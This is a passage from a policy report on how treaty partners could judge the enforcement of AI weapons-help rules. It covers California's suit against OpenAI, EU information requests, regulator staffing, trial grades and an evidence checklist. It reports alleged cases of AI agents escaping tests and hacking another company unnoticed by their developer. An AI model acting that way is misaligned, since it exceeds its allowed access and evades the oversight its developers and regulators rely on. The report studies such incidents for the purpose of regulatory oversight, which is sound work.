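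SB 53 could still play a part in the OpenAI case. A practice can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks another statute, so the state could use a breach of SB 53 to support a claim whose penalties come from the older law. Either way, a treaty partner who looked only for penalties under SB 53 would miss the most important enforcement action in California. The record column of the draft AI matrix should therefore accept cases under any law, as long as the state names the law. Older laws may also last longer, since the July version of the FRONTIER Act would leave them in place.

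California could not use the case as proof that it stops AI help with weapons. The case is about hacking by OpenAI's own test agents, not about making a poison or a bomb. It may not involve help either, because no customer asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. Negotiators who want a ban to cover such attacks should state that it applies to attacks an AI system carries out as well as those it assists. The allegations are also unproven, and no court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke any law.

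The case is useful evidence on a narrower question, whether a government will act against a company that brings it a lot of money. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI companies attracted $366 billion in venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta still sued, and it probably helped that he is elected and does not answer to the governor. On FATF's scale, an assessor would give some credit for the investigation and the lawsuit but would wait for a judgment before treating them as a penalty.

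### What the European Commission has done

The European Commission began enforcement by requesting information. On 29 August 2026, less than a month after its enforcement powers started, its AI Office sent two sets of formal requests to providers of AI models, according to Mondaq. One set covered security, outside evaluations, and how companies monitor their models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients of this set, but they include some of the most advanced developers. The other set went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data.

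If the EU reported only that it had questioned more than 30 AI companies in one month, a treaty partner could easily mistake this for vigorous safety enforcement, when most of the requests concerned the use of copyrighted books and articles. Statistics on requests and inspections need to be broken down by subject.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had replied to the safety requests and that the AI Office was analysing the answers. On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second round of questions, about agents that had escaped from tests. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

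Virkkunen said that both companies had filed incident reports, as the AI Act requires, but that the Commission still had no overall picture. It had learned of some incidents from the press. She also said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. This is a problem for relying on incident reports under a weapons ban. A company that failed to notice its agents breaking into another company for two days might also fail to notice a customer patiently asking about filters and powders.

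Requests for information are a weak form of enforcement, but they leave a useful record. Each must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, and a company that sends incorrect or misleading answers risks a fine. By early December 2026 the Commission had apparently not announced any model evaluation of its own, or any fine, under the rules for general-purpose models.

The EU's ban on AI-generated sexual images without consent began to apply on 2 December. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission sent requests to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta the same day, but under the Digital Services Act, an older law on online platforms. That was reasonable, since the requests were about how people find and download the apps. But enforcement of an AI rule would again appear in the statistics of a different law.

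### Staff and laboratories

Regulators need staff to use their powers. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports that the AI Office was adding 38 people when the EU's enforcement began. The office can interview company staff during investigations, and whistleblowers can use a tool to contact it in confidence. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the work.

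The 38 new officials would be a serious start, but the office also has to supervise copyright, transparency and several kinds of AI system. About as many companies received a copyright letter in August, so assigning one official to each would leave few or none to review weapons tests.

Enforcement also depends on equipment. In September the Commission was still building secure environments in which to test the most advanced models itself, and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this (etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026)). So the EU had the legal power to test a model before it had finished building the environments for it. An examiner should mark the power with an X on the draft matrix and leave the record blank until officials have tested a model there.

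California's capacity is harder to measure. The complaint lists eight lawyers from the attorney general's office besides Bonta. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reports that a year earlier the office had announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Lawyers can build a case from a company's blog posts, emails and published reports, as this complaint partly does, but they can't learn from those documents whether a model will explain how to disperse a toxin, and SB 53 gives them no power to test the model.

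Britain has skilled testers but no power over companies, so headcount is a poor measure of capacity. A more useful measure is whether a regulator could test a model for weapons help without borrowing the company's staff. Few people can do this work, and AI companies pay them far more than governments do. Some will move between companies and government, which gives regulators current knowledge but also officials who may hope to go back. A state should report how many of its testers came from the companies they examine and how long those testers must wait before handling those companies' files. Small countries could share a testing team, much as some already share aviation inspectors.

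### Trial grades for five governments

An assessor could already apply FATF's two scales to rules on AI companies. The grades below are illustrative. They concern AI help with weapons, so the lawsuit against OpenAI has little effect on them.

| | Technical compliance | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| California | Partially compliant: duties to publish and report, but no ban on release | Low: no known case about weapons help |
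| European Union | Largely compliant: compulsory testing, incident reports and large fines | Low so far: questions sent, no published findings |
| China | Partially compliant: general ban on illegal content, but tests need not cover weapons | Impossible to grade from abroad: the regulator does not publish why it rejects a service |
| South Korea | Partially compliant: general duty to reduce risks | Low: the ministry has mostly put off investigations |
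| United Kingdom | Non-compliant: no safety duties for developers of advanced models | Moderate: officials test models for chemical and biological dangers |

The European grade for effectiveness is a little unfair, because FATF would not normally visit a country four months after a law came into force. The treaty should let a state be marked "too early to grade" for perhaps its first two years. After that, the mark should become "low" unless the state can show some enforcement.

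Britain gets a better grade for results than for laws, which rarely happens in money-laundering assessments. An assessor could reasonably argue that Britain deserves a lower grade because its testing is voluntary. But it would be odd for a treaty to rank a country that tests dozens of models below one that has a good statute and tests none. Separate grades for laws and results let treaty partners see both how strong a country's laws are and how much testing it does.

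### When there are few cases

A government with few enforcement cases may reply that its companies follow the law. This can be true, because a good law deters people, and a regulator that does its job should have fewer breaches to punish over time. Britain's clean OPCW inspections don't suggest that the chemical weapons rules have fallen out of use, because inspectors did check for breaches.

The number of penalties therefore means little unless partners also know how hard the regulator looked for breaches. Suppose that one in ten of the chatbots on sale in a country would help a persistent user make a nerve agent. If officials test five chatbots at random, and a test always exposes a bad one, they still have a 59% chance of finding nothing wrong. If they test 30, the chance falls to about 4%. A report of "no breaches found" would be nearly worthless after five tests but quite reassuring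 after 30. Real tests also miss some bad models, so the actual chances of finding nothing would be higher.

Partners can also ask who found the problems that came to light. In a well-supervised industry, inspectors and the companies themselves should find most of them. Hugging Face, not OpenAI or any regulator, noticed the July attack, and the Commission read about some incidents in the newspapers. Until inspectors and companies find most problems themselves, partners should assume that a lack of AI cases reflects a lack of supervision at least as much as good behaviour.

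Governments can also test their own regulators. In 2007 investigators for the US Congress reported that they had invented a company and obtained a real federal licence for radioactive material in its name. The law required a licence, the regulator had staff, and its records would have shown an ordinary approved application. The investigators dropped a second application, to a state regulator, when it became clear that officials there would examine the firm more closely. A similar test of AI companies would be easy to arrange, since American investigators have already tested chatbots by posing as ordinary users. A trusted tester could pose as a customer with an obvious interest in toxins, and the treaty partners would learn whether the company noticed and whether the police heard about it.

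### A checklist for a law in use

The draft matrix and the yearly report would collect the figures. The checklist below is for officials in other countries who have to decide whether to believe them.

| Evidence | What the state should be able to produce | What should raise doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Dates, companies, subjects, and how the regulator chose whom to inspect | The same few companies every year, always with long notice |
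| Findings | Written descriptions of faults, including minor ones | No faults in several years, or serious faults that journalists found first |
| Corrections | What the company changed, by what deadline, and which official confirmed it | The company's own letter as the only proof of the repair |
| Penalties | Reasoned decisions, appeals, and fines compared with the company's revenue | Fines only for small or foreign companies |
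| Tests by officials | Which models they tested, with which safeguards switched off, and results before and after repairs | Tests only of versions that the company picked |

A state need not produce all five in any one year. It can most easily do without penalties, since a regulator that inspects, finds faults and checks the repairs may rarely need to fine anyone. Penalties without inspections are a worse sign, because they suggest that the regulator acts only after a scandal.

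A partner would learn more from one complete file than from most of the totals. In a hypothetical file, an official finds in March that a chatbot's filter fails after 40 messages about a toxin, and the regulator orders a repair by the end of April. In May the official repeats the test, and the filter fails after 60 messages. The regulator fines the company, and in June the chatbot passes. This file would show that the regulator has a competent tester and access to the model, and is willing to punish an incomplete repair. A government could forge such a file, but if the partner's own institute could also run the June test, the government would have to get the chatbot fixed as well.

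By early December 2026, California had opened an investigation and made a claim for penalties, both about hacking, and the Commission had sent two rounds of formal questions about security and escaped agents. Neither had published a case in which an official confirmed that a company had repaired a fault in its model's weapons safeguards.
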